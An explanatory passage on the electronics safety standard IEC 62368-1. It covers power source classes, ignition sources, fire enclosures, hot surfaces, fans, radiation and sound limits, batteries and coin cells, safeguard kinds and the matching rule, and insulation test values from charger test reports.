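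When a fuse blows during either test, the tester repeats the measurement at 125% of the fuse's rated current, presumably because a fuse can carry slightly more than its rating for a long time. Equipment with audio amplifiers needs additional tests under abnormal conditions. For an accessory at the end of a cable, the tester may account for the cable's resistance.

The two measurements don't cover a failure of the supply and the load together. If the current limiter in the printer's supply fails, the board still draws 12 W and the printer works as before, so the owner has no reason to suspect a fault. A later fault could then make the board draw far more than 60 W. The "worst case" in the fire classes includes only one fault, and whether that is enough depends on how likely the first failure is to go unnoticed.

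### One class for different circuits

A designer could build the 24 V supply in several ways:

| What limits the output | Calculation | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|
| An electronic limiter that trips just above 2.5 A | 24 V × 2.5 A | 60 W |
| A 2 A fuse | 24 V × 2 A × 1.25 | 60 W |
| An internal resistance of 2.4 ohms | 24² / (4 × 2.4) | 60 W |

These circuits differ greatly inside, but all three are PS2, provided that no internal fault raises the available power. Each can deliver up to 60 W to a failed component on the printer's board, so the board needs the same protection in each case.

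The class describes the power a circuit can deliver at its terminals. The engineer who designs the printer needs to know only the supply's class, not how the supply works. But the person who classifies the supply has to open it, because the second measurement requires introducing faults inside.

A computer manufacturer can't know what people will plug into its products. IEC therefore caps the power that equipment may deliver to an accessory at PS2, or at similar limits in an annex, unless the accessory itself is likely to comply with the standard. IEC's examples of such accessories include mice, keyboards and scanners. The cap doesn't apply to the loudspeaker outputs of amplifiers, which often have to deliver more than 100 W.

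The class covers only the circuit beyond the point where the power is measured. The mains side of the same 24 V supply can deliver far more than 100 W and needs its own safeguards.

### Potential ignition sources

A PS2 or PS3 circuit has enough power to start a fire. A potential ignition source (PIS) is IEC's term for a place in the circuit where a fire could start. It may be a point where an arc can form or a part that can get too hot.

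An arcing PIS can occur at a switch, a connector, a soldered or crimped joint, or a circuit-board track that breaks after a fault. It has to meet both of these conditions:

V_p > 50 V

V_p × I_rms > 15

V_p is the peak voltage across the open gap after three seconds, and I_rms is the RMS current in amperes. For a 60 V DC connector carrying 0.3 A, the product is 18, so the connector counts as an arcing PIS. At 0.2 A the product is 12, which is too low. On 230 V mains, which peaks at about 325 V, 46 mA is enough, so a connection feeding an 11 W load qualifies. The 24 V printer supply can't produce an arcing PIS, presumably because an arc is hard to sustain at such a low voltage.

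IEC exempts connections that are unlikely to open, such as machine-made crimps. It also exempts parallel connections if the remaining ones can carry the full power after one fails.

A resistive PIS is a part that turns too much power into heat. In the 2018 edition, a part in a PS2 or PS3 circuit qualifies if it dissipates more than 15 W, measured either after 30 seconds of normal operation or 30 seconds after a fault. In a circuit with electronic limiting, a part also qualifies if it dissipates more than 100 W between 3 and 30 seconds after the fault.

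No part of the printer's board can be a resistive PIS in normal use, because the whole board draws only 12 W, but a part could become one after a fault. If a transistor partly fails, leaving a resistance of 10 ohms, it draws 2.4 A and turns almost 58 W into heat without tripping the limiter. If the transistor fails as a dead short, the limiter shuts off the supply.

Neither kind of PIS can exist in a PS1 circuit, since by definition the power isn't there.

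### Preventing ignition

In normal and abnormal use, the basic safeguard for every class is that nothing may ignite. No part may get hotter than 90% of its spontaneous ignition temperature in degrees Celsius, so a plastic that ignites by itself at 400 °C may reach 360 °C. Most plastic parts outside a fire enclosure must also meet a modest flammability rating or withstand a wire heated to 550 °C. Very small parts are exempt, as are parts such as ink tubes and rubber rollers that need particular materials to work.

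For single faults, the manufacturer can either reduce the likelihood of ignition or control the spread of fire, and can use different strategies for different parts of a product. IEC's 2025 explanatory report still presents these strategies as Method 1 and Method 2.

Under the first strategy, the manufacturer has to show that faults don't start a fire. The tester introduces the relevant faults one at a time and monitors the temperatures until they settle. No part may keep burning. If the result is doubtful, the tester repeats the fault twice with new components. If a conductor burns through, the tester bridges the gap and continues, so a product can't pass only because the conductor happened to break at the right moment. A product may rely on a fuse. If the fuse meets the IEC fuse standard, it has to open within one second. Any other fuse has to do so three times in a row or go through a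 longer test.

The faults a tester should simulate can differ between fire and shock. In UL Solutions' *IEC 62368-1 Knowledge HUB FAQ*, engineers considered a chip in which basic insulation separates the control circuit from a power transistor. They saw no need to short-circuit that insulation when testing for shock, but thought testers should do so when using this strategy for fire. They added that the standard might need refining on this point.

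The manufacturer also has to keep fuel away from every potential ignition source. IEC defines a cone-shaped space around the source, roughly where a flame would be, which points upwards whichever way the product stands. Combustible material inside this space must have a volume of less than 1,750 cubic millimetres (a cube with sides of about 12 mm), weigh less than 4 grams, or resist fire well enough. Alternatively, the manufacturer can block the flame with a barrier. This only deflects the flame, whose volume stays nearly constant, so the manufacturer then has to work out where it would go.

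The tester also has to assume that combustible material covers the outside of the product, as if someone had thrown a blanket over it.

This strategy applies only to circuits that can draw no more than 4,000 W. IEC assumes that equipment with an ordinary household plug stays within this limit. For equipment with an industrial plug or a permanent connection, the mains voltage multiplied by the rating of the building's fuse or circuit breaker must not exceed 4,000 W. A 230 V supply with a 16 A breaker qualifies at 3,680 W, but one with a 20 A breaker does not.

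### Containing a fire

Under the second strategy, the manufacturer accepts that a component may burn but prevents the fire from spreading. According to another UL brief (2014), the first strategy relies mainly on fault tests and the second on selecting suitable components and materials in advance.

The materials have standard flammability ratings. Plastics rated HB burn slowly when a sample lies horizontally. Plastics rated V-2, V-1 or V-0, in rising order of quality, go out by themselves when the sample hangs vertically, although V-2 may drip burning material. The 5VA and 5VB ratings require the plastic to withstand a larger flame. The requirements for single faults are roughly as follows:

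| Class | Reducing the likelihood of ignition | Controlling the spread of fire |
|---|---|---|
| PS1 | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| PS2 | No sustained flaming in fault tests; ignition sources separated from fuel | V-1 circuit boards and flame-tested wire insulation; other components made of V-2 material, mounted on V-1 material, very small, or protected in some other way |
| PS3 | Same as PS2, up to 4,000 W | Everything required for PS2, stricter rules for connectors, and a fire enclosure |

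A fire enclosure is a housing that keeps flames in. It can be the product's outer case or a box inside it. IEC 62368-1 requires V-1 plastic or a material that doesn't burn, such as metal, for circuits up to 4,000 W, and 5VA or 5VB plastic above that. Materials that pass the standard's own flame tests are also acceptable. A combustible enclosure must be at least 13 mm from an arcing PIS and 5 mm from a resistive one, unless it is made of V-0 plastic or withstands a small test flame at the point where it is closer.

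Most enclosures need openings for cooling. Above an ignition source in a PS3 circuit, openings of up to 5 mm in every direction, or slots up to 1 mm wide, need no test. Below the source, the limits are 3 mm for openings and 1 mm for slot width, and they apply within a vertical cylinder 30 mm across that extends downwards indefinitely. This is presumably because burning plastic drips. Under components made of V-1 material, the limits double to 6 mm and 2 mm. Side openings have hardly any fire limits, except where they are low enough for falling material to reach them. Fixed equipment that stands on a concrete floor needs no bottom if it carries a warning.

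The printer's board is a PS2 circuit, so it needs no fire enclosure under either strategy. To prevent ignition, the manufacturer would introduce faults on the board, including faults in that transistor, check that nothing keeps burning, and keep combustible parts out of the flame cone. To control the spread of fire, it would use a V-1 board, suitable wires and suitable components, and could skip most of the fault tests. UL Solutions notes an exception for rechargeable lithium batteries. If the printer had one, the battery's cells would need a fire enclosure of at least V-1 material unless they were PS1.

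The manufacturer could also change the circuit's class by changing the limiter. A 0.6 A limiter would hold the supply to 14.4 W, making the circuit PS1, with no need for an additional safeguard against faults. The limiter could still let through short peaks, because the power is measured only after three seconds. With a 5 A limiter, the circuit would deliver 120 W and become PS3.

The second strategy depends much less on predicting how a component will fail. On the IEEE's product safety mailing list, one member objected that short-circuiting an electrolytic capacitor in a test didn't reproduce the failure they had in mind. Rich, another member, replied that the standard treats components as liable to overheat and burn unless they are safeguards. Above 15 W the capacitor would have to be far enough from flammable materials, and above 100 W it would have to be in a fire enclosure. Rich's reply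 simplifies the rules, and a manufacturer that chooses to prevent ignition still relies on the list of faults. Engineers grade the circuit instead of the component because the power available to a component limits how much heat it can produce, however it fails.

### What changed in 2023

UL Solutions' *Certification Impact Analysis* (2023), which compares the third and fourth editions, lists no change to the 15 W and 100 W limits. The committee clarified that, for the first measurement, the tester adjusts the resistor until the supply delivers its maximum power in a steady state. The definition of mains no longer includes the statement that mains power counts as PS3, because a supply's power level doesn't determine whether it is mains.

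A part is now a resistive PIS if it dissipates more than 15 W for longer than 30 seconds in normal use, in abnormal use or after a single fault. The committee dropped the 100 W criterion to make the measurement more practical, and UL Solutions writes that this does not compromise safety. A part that gives off 150 W for 25 seconds and then burns out is therefore not a resistive PIS, although it releases more than eight times as much heat as one giving off 15 W for 30 seconds. Fault tests should still identify the hazard if the part catches fire, but it no longer has to be kept away from fuel because of its heat.

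The committee also separated preventing ignition more clearly from controlling the spread of fire. Potential ignition sources (PISs) now matter mainly for preventing ignition. For controlling the spread of fire, parts of a PS2 circuit other than rechargeable lithium batteries no longer count as resistive ignition sources, while all components and current-carrying parts of a PS3 circuit count as them without a test. A manufacturer can declare any part a PIS instead of measuring it, much as it can declare a source class 3.

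Some products may need a fire enclosure for the first time under the 2023 edition. Manufacturers used the "limited power source" category in the old information technology standard to show that a circuit didn't need one. Under the 2018 edition, such circuits still counted as PS2 for controlling the spread of fire. The 2023 edition narrows this rule, and UL Solutions expects that manufacturers will have to reclassify internal circuits. Most circuits will meet the PS2 limits, but a few won't.

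Other changes give manufacturers more freedom. Under the first strategy, they can now test whether a flame would ignite material outside an opening instead of having to assume that it would. A side wall's thickness can help its openings meet the requirements, and the rules are easier for the bottoms of professional equipment in places such as data centres, where combustible material is unlikely to be nearby.

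The committee also exempted loudspeaker drivers, the parts that produce the sound, from most of the flammability requirements because their designs had never fitted the rules well. UL Solutions reports that the group behind the proposal also pointed to the lack of incidents suggesting that traditional loudspeakers were unsafe. The exemption is meant to last until someone proposes better requirements or new incidents reveal a problem. For loudspeakers, the committee has gone back to relying on accidents to reveal hazards, even though a loudspeaker on a PS3 circuit has as much power available to it as any other component there.

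## Heat, moving parts, radiation and the cases that fit badly

The classes for shock and fire both come from meter readings. IEC uses the same three grades for hot surfaces (thermal sources, TS1 to TS3), for moving, sharp or heavy parts (mechanical sources, MS1 to MS3) and for light, X-rays and sound (radiation sources, RS1 to RS3). Some of these grades also start from a measurement, while others depend on an engineer's judgement or on another committee's classes. IEC has no three-class table for chemicals, batteries or coin cells.

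### Hot surfaces

Temperature alone doesn't determine whether a surface burns someone. Metal at 60 °C hurts more than wood at 60 °C because it passes heat to the skin faster, and a long touch does more harm than a short one. IEC therefore sets its limits by material and by how long people are likely to touch the part. The TS1 limits in the 2018 text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) reprints in BIS's *IS/IEC 62368-1:2018* (2018), are in degrees Celsius:

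| Expected contact | Metal | Glass, porcelain | Plastic, rubber | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn on the body, over 8 hours | 43–48 | 43–48 | 43–48 | 43–48 |
| 1 minute to 8 hours, such as a phone | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 seconds to 1 minute | 51 | 56 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 to 10 seconds | 60 | 71 | 77 | 107 |
| Under 1 second, no need to touch | 70 | 85 | 94 | 140 |

For contact longer than a minute, the material doesn't matter, presumably because the skin has time to warm to nearly the temperature of the surface.

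The TS2 limits are 10 degrees higher than the TS1 limits in every row except the first, which has no TS2 limit, and anything hotter is TS3. UL (2010) described the same 10-degree step in a brief on touch temperatures. The uniform step looks more like a convention than a second set of measurements, because 10 extra degrees in metal send more heat into a finger than 10 extra degrees in wood.

The expected contact time can matter as much as the temperature. A plastic lid at 75 °C is TS1 if people touch it for a few seconds, because the TS1 limit is then 77 °C. If they hold it for half a minute, it is TS3, because it exceeds even the TS2 limit of 70 °C. The manufacturer decides which contact time applies, as long as the choice fits the intended use in the instructions. UL warned its customers that contact time mattered considerably more than it had under the two older standards.

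For devices that people wear for less than eight hours, the manufacturer picks a limit between 48 °C for one minute and 43 °C for eight hours. IEC's example is a headset whose battery lasts two hours. The 2018 text allowed a fault to heat a TS1 surface up to the TS2 limits. According to UL Solutions, the 2023 edition no longer allows this for wearables, which are in constant contact with the skin.

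If a malfunction is evident, no temperature limit applies. The committee seems to assume that people will leave a visibly broken product alone.

Wireless chargers show how temperature can be a poor proxy for heat. A charger can warm up a metal object left on it, so testers place a steel disc, an aluminium ring and a piece of aluminium foil on the charger. In 2018, none of them could exceed 70 °C. In 2023, after reviewing more research, the committee raised the limits to 85 °C for the disc, 120 °C for the ring and 155 °C for the foil. Even at 155 °C, the foil holds so little heat that it cools almost as soon as a finger touches it. The committee could correct the limits because it knew that temperature was a proxy for the heat that reaches the skin.

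### Fans, edges and falling equipment

Fans have the most elaborate formula of any mechanical source. The engineer first calculates a factor *K*:

K = 6 × 10⁻⁷ × m × r² × N²

Here *m* is the mass of the rotating part in kilograms, *r* the radius to the blade tip in millimetres and *N* the speed in revolutions per minute. For fans of the same shape, *K* is proportional to kinetic energy. The class then depends on both speed and *K*:

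| Blades | MS1 | MS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic | N/15,000 + K/2,400 ≤ 1 | N/44,000 + K/7,200 ≤ 1 |
| Other materials | N/15,000 + K/2,400 ≤ 1 | N/22,000 + K/3,600 ≤ 1 |

A fan that exceeds the MS2 limit is MS3. Speed and *K* each use up part of one allowance, and the two parts are added, as they are for a circuit with both AC and DC.

A fan with a rotating mass of 50 grams and a radius of 60 mm is just inside MS1 at 4,000 revolutions per minute, where *K* is 1,728 and the MS1 sum is 0.99. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, *K* is 3,888. The fan is then MS2 if its blades are plastic, with an MS2 sum of 0.68, but MS3 if it has metal blades of the same mass, because the sum rises to 1.35. At 8,000 revolutions per minute, it is MS3 with either material.

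An engineer can do this calculation from a data sheet before anyone touches the fan. But in a note that BIS reprints, IEC writes that a part's ability to injure depends not only on its kinetic energy but also on the shape and elasticity of its surface, its velocity, and the masses of the equipment and the body part. IEC concludes that it can classify moving parts only by "typical experience and engineering judgement".

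The standard gives no formula for sharp edges and corners, or for gears, rollers and other moving parts. Their rows in the table only repeat the general definitions of the classes. A footnote describes an injury as something for which a person may need a doctor or a hospital emergency department. This helps, but an engineer must still look at an edge and predict what it would do to a hand, and two laboratories that disagreed would have no number to settle the matter.

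IEC 62368-1 assigns some kinds of parts directly to MS3, with no MS1 or MS2 level for them. The cutters of a paper shredder are one example. Picture tubes more than 160 mm across and lamps above a certain internal pressure are also MS3, because they can implode or explode.

Heavy equipment can hurt someone by falling, so IEC also grades mass:

| | MS1 | MS2 | MS3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment in general | Up to 7 kg | Up to 25 kg | Over 25 kg |
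| On a wall, ceiling or other structure | Up to 1 kg, no higher than 2 m | Over 1 kg, no higher than 2 m | Anything higher than 2 m |

The mass includes paper, ink and other supplies inside the equipment. Mass and mounting height are easy to measure, but the classes don't follow the energy of a fall. A 500-gram wireless access point on a ceiling 2.5 metres up would hit the floor with about 12 joules and is MS3. A 20 kg television on a wall at 1.9 metres would hit it with about 370 joules and is MS2. The committee presumably drew the line at 2 metres because anything higher can land on someone's head. The television also needs instructions saying that it is suitable only for heights up to 2 metres, or it is MS3.

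The television is also hard to reconcile with the definition of class 2 as painful but not injurious. IEC 62368-1 requires every MS2 or MS3 television to come with a warning that it may fall, "causing serious personal injury or death". The warning is right, since a 20 kg television can easily kill a small child. So MS2 can't mean "no injury" here. In practice, the mass classes mostly determine which stability tests are needed, which is a sensible way to allocate testing but doesn't grade equipment by harm. MS1 equipment needs no stability tests. A floor-standing MS3 cabinet has to stay upright when tilted by 10 degrees, under a downward force, and while someone moves it, whereas an MS2 cabinet needs only the last of these tests.

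### Light and X-rays

For lasers and lamps, the committee relied on other committees' existing work. The row for most lasers refers to IEC 60825-1, which has eight laser classes, from Class 1 to Class 4. IEC doesn't map these classes onto RS1, RS2 and RS3, and according to a note, the laser classes do not classify the radiation source. Products for ordinary and instructed persons are not allowed to be in the two highest laser classes, 3B and 4.

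IEC 62471 sorts lamps into an exempt group and three risk groups. Engineers grade each hazard separately, because ultraviolet light can injure the skin and eyes, blue light can damage the retina, and infrared can heat the cornea and lens. A lamp may belong to group 2 for ultraviolet and group 3 for infrared. No single measure covers both, so the engineer puts the lamp in the higher-risk group, group 3.

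X-rays do have numerical limits, which mattered mainly for picture tubes. The limits are given in picoamperes per kilogram, a measure of how strongly the rays ionise air. IEC sets the RS1 limit at 36 picoamperes per kilogram, or 5 microsieverts per hour, at a distance of 50 mm, and notes that this agrees with the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection. The RS2 limit is 185 picoamperes per kilogram, or 25 microsieverts per hour, but at 100 mm and with the covers off.

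Nobody can feel X-rays at these levels, so the middle class's description, "painful, but not an injury", has no obvious meaning for them. That class also makes little difference to the product, so the scale in effect has two classes. IEC requires an equipment safeguard between any X-ray source above RS1 and every person, including skilled persons, and the radiation leaving the product must stay within RS1 even after a single fault.

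### Sound and the limit that adds up

The sound limits apply to personal music players, which include any phone that plays music. Under the older of two methods, testers turn the volume to maximum, play a standard noise and average the sound level over 30 seconds in dB(A), a decibel scale weighted for human hearing. The player is RS1 up to 85 dB(A), RS2 up to 100 dB(A) and RS3 above that. A player that can analyse songs may use each song's average level instead, which allows a higher volume setting for quiet classical music.

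A player's manufacturer often can't know which headphones someone will plug in, so IEC limits the output of players with a standard socket to 27 millivolts for RS1 and 150 millivolts for RS2. It also requires headphones sold separately to need at least 75 millivolts to produce 94 dB(A). Headphones at that minimum produce 85 dB(A) at 27 millivolts and 100 dB(A) at 150 millivolts. This lets separate companies make players and headphones that stay within the limits when used together, without having to coordinate.

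The second method measures how much sound a person has received over time. IEC sets 100% of the sound dose at 80 dB(A) for 40 hours. Sound energy rises tenfold with every 10 dB, so if equal energy counts as an equal dose, a listener reaches 100% after 4 hours at 90 dB(A) or 24 minutes at 100 dB(A). At that point the source becomes RS2. The player must warn the listener and prompt for an acknowledgement, and it must lower its output to RS1 if the listener doesn't respond. It repeats the warning at least every time the listener receives another 100%. The player must also either limit the 30-second average to 100 dB(A) or warn the listener when the sound reaches that level.

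Someone who starts on Monday and listens for an hour a day at 90 dB(A) adds 25% to the measured sound dose each day. The player is RS1 on Monday and RS2 by Thursday evening, although the volume hasn't changed. The class describes the listener's exposure as well as the player, and the player measures only part of that exposure. Concerts, noisy workplaces and other devices add to the damage, and IEC only asks manufacturers to make users aware of this. If two people share a phone, the measured dose will be wrong for both.

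This is still a better match for how people lose their hearing, and the committee wrote in 2018 that it intended to drop the older method eventually. UL Solutions found no considerable technical changes to the radiation clause in the 2023 edition. But class 2 again doesn't match its definition. Sound at 90 dB(A) isn't painful, and the warning at 100% must mention the risk of hearing damage or loss, which is an injury.

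### Chemicals

IEC 62368-1 covers hazardous substances in a separate clause and doesn't sort them into classes. The main rule is to keep the substance in a container that is robust enough to last for the product's lifetime and that its contents won't degrade. Testers examine how the chemical affects the container's material and run mechanical tests, after which the container must not leak. Where containment isn't practical, the instructions have to specify protective equipment, such as gloves. Substances outside this clause are left to legislation, such as the European rules on restricted substances.

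The three-block model also applies to chemicals. IEC's 2025 explanatory report includes a "Model for chemical injury" and a table on controlling chemical hazards. But chemicals are hard to place on a common scale. A gram of ink and a gram of battery electrolyte do very different things to a body, and the effect of either depends on whether someone swallows it, inhales it or spills it on their skin.

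A single substance can have a numerical exposure limit. For ozone, which some printers and copiers give off, IEC cites a typical long-term limit of 0.1 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. IEC could have defined three classes by concentration, but the concentration in a room also depends on the room's size and ventilation, which the manufacturer doesn't control. IEC therefore requires the manufacturer to state in the instructions that people must take precautions to keep the concentration safe.

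### Lithium batteries

In the 2018 edition, the clause on hazardous substances refers to Annex M, which covers batteries. The 2023 edition moves that reference to the general requirements. Either place is defensible, because a battery is a chemical, electrical and thermal source at once.

A phone battery might store 15 watt-hours, or 54,000 joules. Its terminals are at about 4 volts, which is ES1, so anyone may touch them. The power source classes describe the power a battery can deliver at its terminals. But a damaged cell can short-circuit internally and turn its stored energy into heat without any current passing through the terminals, so a current limiter in the phone doesn't help.

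The danger also doesn't always increase with a single quantity. The standard defines both a highest and a lowest specified charging temperature for lithium batteries, because a battery can be too cold to charge safely as well as too hot. An engineer has to keep voltage, current and temperature within a safe region, which three classes separated by single limits can't describe.

Annex M therefore contains rules about cell standards, charging safeguards, enclosures and instructions. It uses magnitudes mostly to decide when a rule applies. For example, UL Solutions reports that the 2023 edition exempts rechargeable lithium coin cells from the additional safeguards if their internal resistance exceeds 3 ohms, because they have less energy to release. By the maximum power formula, a 3.7 V cell with 3 ohms of internal resistance could deliver at most about 1.1 W.

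The 2023 edition also covers batteries whose safety depends on electronics or software. Small batteries inside stationary equipment may meet the standard for portable batteries instead of the stricter one for industrial batteries. But if they rely on electronics or software as a safeguard, those controls must meet the stricter standard's requirements, or the manufacturer must add another safeguard, such as a fire enclosure.

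### Swallowed coin cells

Small children have died after swallowing coin cells, which are about as safe as an energy source can be by every class described so far. A typical non-rechargeable coin cell supplies 3 volts, one-twentieth of the ES1 limit. It can deliver very little power, weighs a few grams, and has no sharp edges or hot surfaces. But if a child swallows one, it can lodge in the throat, where its current makes the fluid around it alkaline enough to burn through tissue.

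The ES1 limit is suitable for touching a coin cell, but it depends on brief contact with dry skin. If a swallowed cell lodges in the throat, the contact is wet and can last for hours, and the harm comes from the chemical reaction that the current drives, not from muscle contraction.

IEC 62368-1 handles coin cells with a rule about access. In the 2023 edition, the construction requirements depend on whether someone needs a tool, such as a screwdriver or a coin, to open the battery compartment. They are aimed mainly at remote controls and similar devices that children can reach. Computers and servers are exempt from most of the rule if the battery's location makes a child unlikely to remove it, but they still need a warning.

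American regulators didn't consider this sufficient. In September 2023 they published rules under Reese's Law, which is meant to keep young children from swallowing such batteries. According to UL Solutions, the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that a dedicated standard, UL 4200A, met the law but that IEC 62368-1:2023 and its American counterpart did not. The American and Canadian version of the fourth edition was therefore due to refer to UL 4200A for consumer equipment.

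### What a quantity needs for the classes to work

An engineer has to be able to measure the quantity that sets the grade, or calculate it from the design, before anyone uses the product. Voltage, surface temperature and fan speed qualify. The sharpness of an edge might qualify one day, but IEC has no measurement for it, so the grade depends on whoever inspects the edge. The manufacturer can measure a music player's output in advance but not the listener's habits, so the player has to finish classifying the sound dose during use.

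More of the quantity must also be at least as dangerous as less of it. Otherwise a source could exceed a limit and become safer. Charging temperature fails this requirement. Lamps meet it separately for each type of harm, which is why a lamp can be classed by its worst result. Each chemical could be ranked by concentration, but a common scale would need a way to compare different chemicals.

Finally, someone has to know how the body or material at risk responds to the quantity, and by what route the quantity reaches it. This is the hardest requirement to meet because it takes experiments or experience, which precise measurement can't replace. A television's mass is easy to measure, and a heavier one generally does more harm if it falls on someone, but there is no injury threshold at exactly 25 kg. IEC can state a coin cell's voltage to a fraction of a volt, and the limits for touching it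 are well founded, but they are based on current passing through the skin of hands and feet, so they can't be used to grade the harm the same cell does in a child's throat.

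## Matching safeguards to classes and people

After grading an energy source, engineers must decide what to put between it and the people who can reach it. Under IEC 62368-1, this depends only on the class of the source and the kind of person. The standard mostly specifies how many safeguards are needed, so a lot depends on what IEC accepts as a safeguard.

### Six kinds of safeguard

IEC (2018) groups safeguards by where the protection comes from:

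| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A physical part of the product | Insulation around a live wire |
| Installation | A physical part of the building or site | The earth connection behind a wall socket |
| Personal | Something a person wears | Insulated gloves |
| Instructional | A symbol, text or sound that prompts a certain behaviour | A notice to unplug the telephone cable before opening the cover |
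| Precautionary | The care an instructed person takes around class 2 energy | Keeping fingers off a live contact while clearing a paper jam |
| Skill | What a skilled person knows and does around class 2 or 3 energy | Measuring a live circuit without touching it |

Only equipment safeguards are fully under the manufacturer's control. Protective earthing, for example, runs partly through the product and partly through the building, and it does nothing until someone plugs the product into an earthed socket. IEC sets no requirements for the building's wiring, the gloves or the training. It assumes that the earthing works, that gloves are available when the manufacturer specifies them, and that a person it calls skilled really has the skill. (The groups aren't watertight either. IEC defines a personal safeguard as something worn on the body, then gives an insulating floor mat as an example.)

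### Basic, supplementary, double and reinforced

Safeguards of any kind are also classified by role. A basic safeguard works in normal and abnormal use. A supplementary safeguard is added to a basic safeguard and takes over if the basic one fails. Together they form a double safeguard. A reinforced safeguard is one safeguard that works in normal use, in abnormal use and after a single fault.

On a mains wire, one layer of insulation can be the basic safeguard and a second, independent layer can be the supplementary safeguard. Together they form a double safeguard. A single layer that protects as well as both is a reinforced safeguard. Under IEC 62368-1, a manufacturer can use a reinforced safeguard in place of any other kind, and a double safeguard in place of a reinforced one.

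The definition of a single fault covers the failure of one component or one safeguard, "but not a reinforced safeguard". Testers may therefore disable a basic safeguard to see whether the supplementary one holds, but they never disable a reinforced one. Because testers assume that a reinforced safeguard won't fail, it has to pass tougher tests beforehand.

The basic safeguard against fire is to prevent ignition, and a fire enclosure can be a supplementary safeguard. IEC lists no reinforced equipment safeguard against fire.

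### The matching rule

The general rule fits in nine cells:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | None | Basic safeguard | Double or reinforced safeguard |
| Instructed person | None | The person's own precautions | Double or reinforced safeguard |
| Skilled person | None | The person's own skill | The person's own skill, plus an equipment safeguard against touching a second class 3 source by accident |

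In its 2015 explanatory report, IEC gives the same rule as the number of safeguards required between the source and the person. For class 1, 2 and 3 sources respectively, an ordinary person needs 0, 1 and 2 safeguards, an instructed person needs 0, 0 and 2, and a skilled person needs 0, 0 and "0 or 1". These numbers don't include people's own care.

Class 1 sources need no safeguard because they don't hurt anyone. Some faults can push a class 1 source up to the class 2 limits. The source stays in class 1, but IEC notes that it may then need a warning.

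An ordinary person needs one safeguard against a class 2 source. If that safeguard fails, the source can cause pain but not injury. A second safeguard would only prevent this pain, which the IEC tolerates after a failure.

If a class 3 source has only one basic safeguard, someone could be injured when it fails, so an ordinary person needs two safeguards or a reinforced one. For ordinary people, the number of safeguards needed is therefore the class number minus one. After any one failure, either a safeguard remains or the energy is too low to injure.

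For an instructed person, training replaces the barrier against class 2, and a lapse of attention then causes a moment of pain. IEC defines precautions as protection against class 2 only, so the equipment has to protect an instructed office worker from class 3 as thoroughly as it protects a young child. IEC could have let training replace one of the two safeguards against class 3, but the stricter rule is sensible because a person who has learned to clear paper jams may not recognise a source that can kill.

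For class 3 energy sources, the number of required safeguards falls from two for an instructed person to none for a skilled person, the biggest step in the table. Technicians often have to measure or repair circuits with the covers off, which a barrier would prevent. No laboratory test supports the drop, because IEC assumes that the technician's skill is effective. IEC adds requirements that protect skilled people too when a machine has a space large enough for a whole limb or head.

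### The second class 3 source

IEC requires a safeguard between a technician servicing one class 3 source and any other class 3 source nearby that isn't being serviced. Skill only helps when the technician has time to use it, and IEC noted in its 2011 explanatory report that a flinch or a cramped space can bring the technician into contact with the other source.

Suppose a technician leans into a large cabinet to measure a live power supply. The supply can be left bare because the technician is watching it and needs access to it, but a live metal bar behind the technician's shoulder needs a cover. The introduction to the 2018 text describes this rule as protection against sources outside the person's view, typically in equipment that someone has to enter partly or completely. The 2015 report adds that a safeguard may be necessary if a source isn't obvious.

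### When the user removes the safeguard

Ordinary people sometimes have to remove a basic safeguard to service a product. IEC 62368-1 allows this for class 2 sources if they will see an instruction before they remove it. The instruction has to show where the source is, how to avoid getting hurt and how to put the safeguard back. For equipment used at home, it also has to warn adults that children must not remove the safeguard. The general rule has no such provision for class 3 sources.

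A manufacturer can also reduce the number of safeguards by restricting who gets near the product. Equipment meant only for restricted access areas, such as a locked server room, needs the protection that the table gives for instructed and skilled people. The lock then provides part of the protection, and the manufacturer has to trust the building's owner to keep the door locked.

### The order of preference

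The matching rule sets a minimum for each class but doesn't tell a designer whether to weaken a source or put barriers around it. For that, IEC follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that write safety standards. In the 2015 report, IEC sets the two lists side by side:

| Guide 51 | IEC 62368-1 |
|---|---|
| 1. Inherently safe design | Limiting all energy to class 1 |
| 2. Guards and protective devices | Equipment safeguards, then installation safeguards |
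| 3. Information for users | Behavioural safeguards, then instructional safeguards |

Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first because it is likely to stay effective. Even well-designed guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. A class 1 source does not depend on a guard for safety.

The designer of a charger can apply the first step to the output but needs the second step for the mains side.

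IEC writes only that it "generally" follows this order, in an introduction that isn't binding. A manufacturer can comply with the matching rule by putting a reinforced safeguard around a class 3 source, even if a class 1 source would have worked. But cost often pushes designers toward the class 1 source, which Guide 51 also favors, because it saves them from building and testing barriers.

Guide 51 also states that information must not replace the correct use of design measures and guards. IEC 62368-1 lets an instruction replace an equipment safeguard that would stop the product from working. Its examples are the hot parts inside an office photocopier and the cutter for continuous paper on a commercial printer. The exception is hard to avoid, because a cutter that can't reach the paper is useless, but the designer and the laboratory have to judge when a guard would really stop the product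 from working.

### How a safeguard proves itself

Insulation requires minimum distances between conductors. Clearance is the shortest path between two conductors through air, and creepage distance is the shortest path between them along a surface, where dirt and moisture can let current through. Waltek Testing Group's *Test Report* (2026) on a 65 W wall charger gives typical values for mains circuits. Basic insulation needed a clearance of 1.5 mm and a creepage distance of 2.5 mm. Reinforced insulation needed twice those distances, 3 mm and 5 mm.

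These clearances apply up to 2,000 metres above sea level. Thin air breaks down more easily, so a laboratory that approves a product for higher altitudes has to increase the clearances. TÜV Rheinland's *Test Report IEC 62368-1* (2022) on a similar 68 W charger covers use at up to 5,000 metres. TÜV Rheinland multiplied the clearances by 1.48, which raised the 3 mm clearance to about 4.5 mm, and left the 5 mm creepage distance unchanged.

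Next comes the electric strength test, in which testers apply a high voltage across the insulation and check that it doesn't break down. Waltek Testing Group used 2,500 V DC for basic insulation and 4,000 V DC for reinforced insulation. The transformer in the charger runs at about 61 kHz, and insulation is weaker at high frequencies, so the laboratory also calculated a minimum test voltage for it:

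V_test = 1.2 × 2 × V_peak / K_R

V_peak is the highest voltage across the insulation, and K_R is a factor for how well the material withstands the frequency. The 2 is presumably there because the insulation is reinforced. With a V_peak of 560 V and a K_R of 0.46, the minimum test voltage is 2,922 V, so the 4,000 V test was more than enough.

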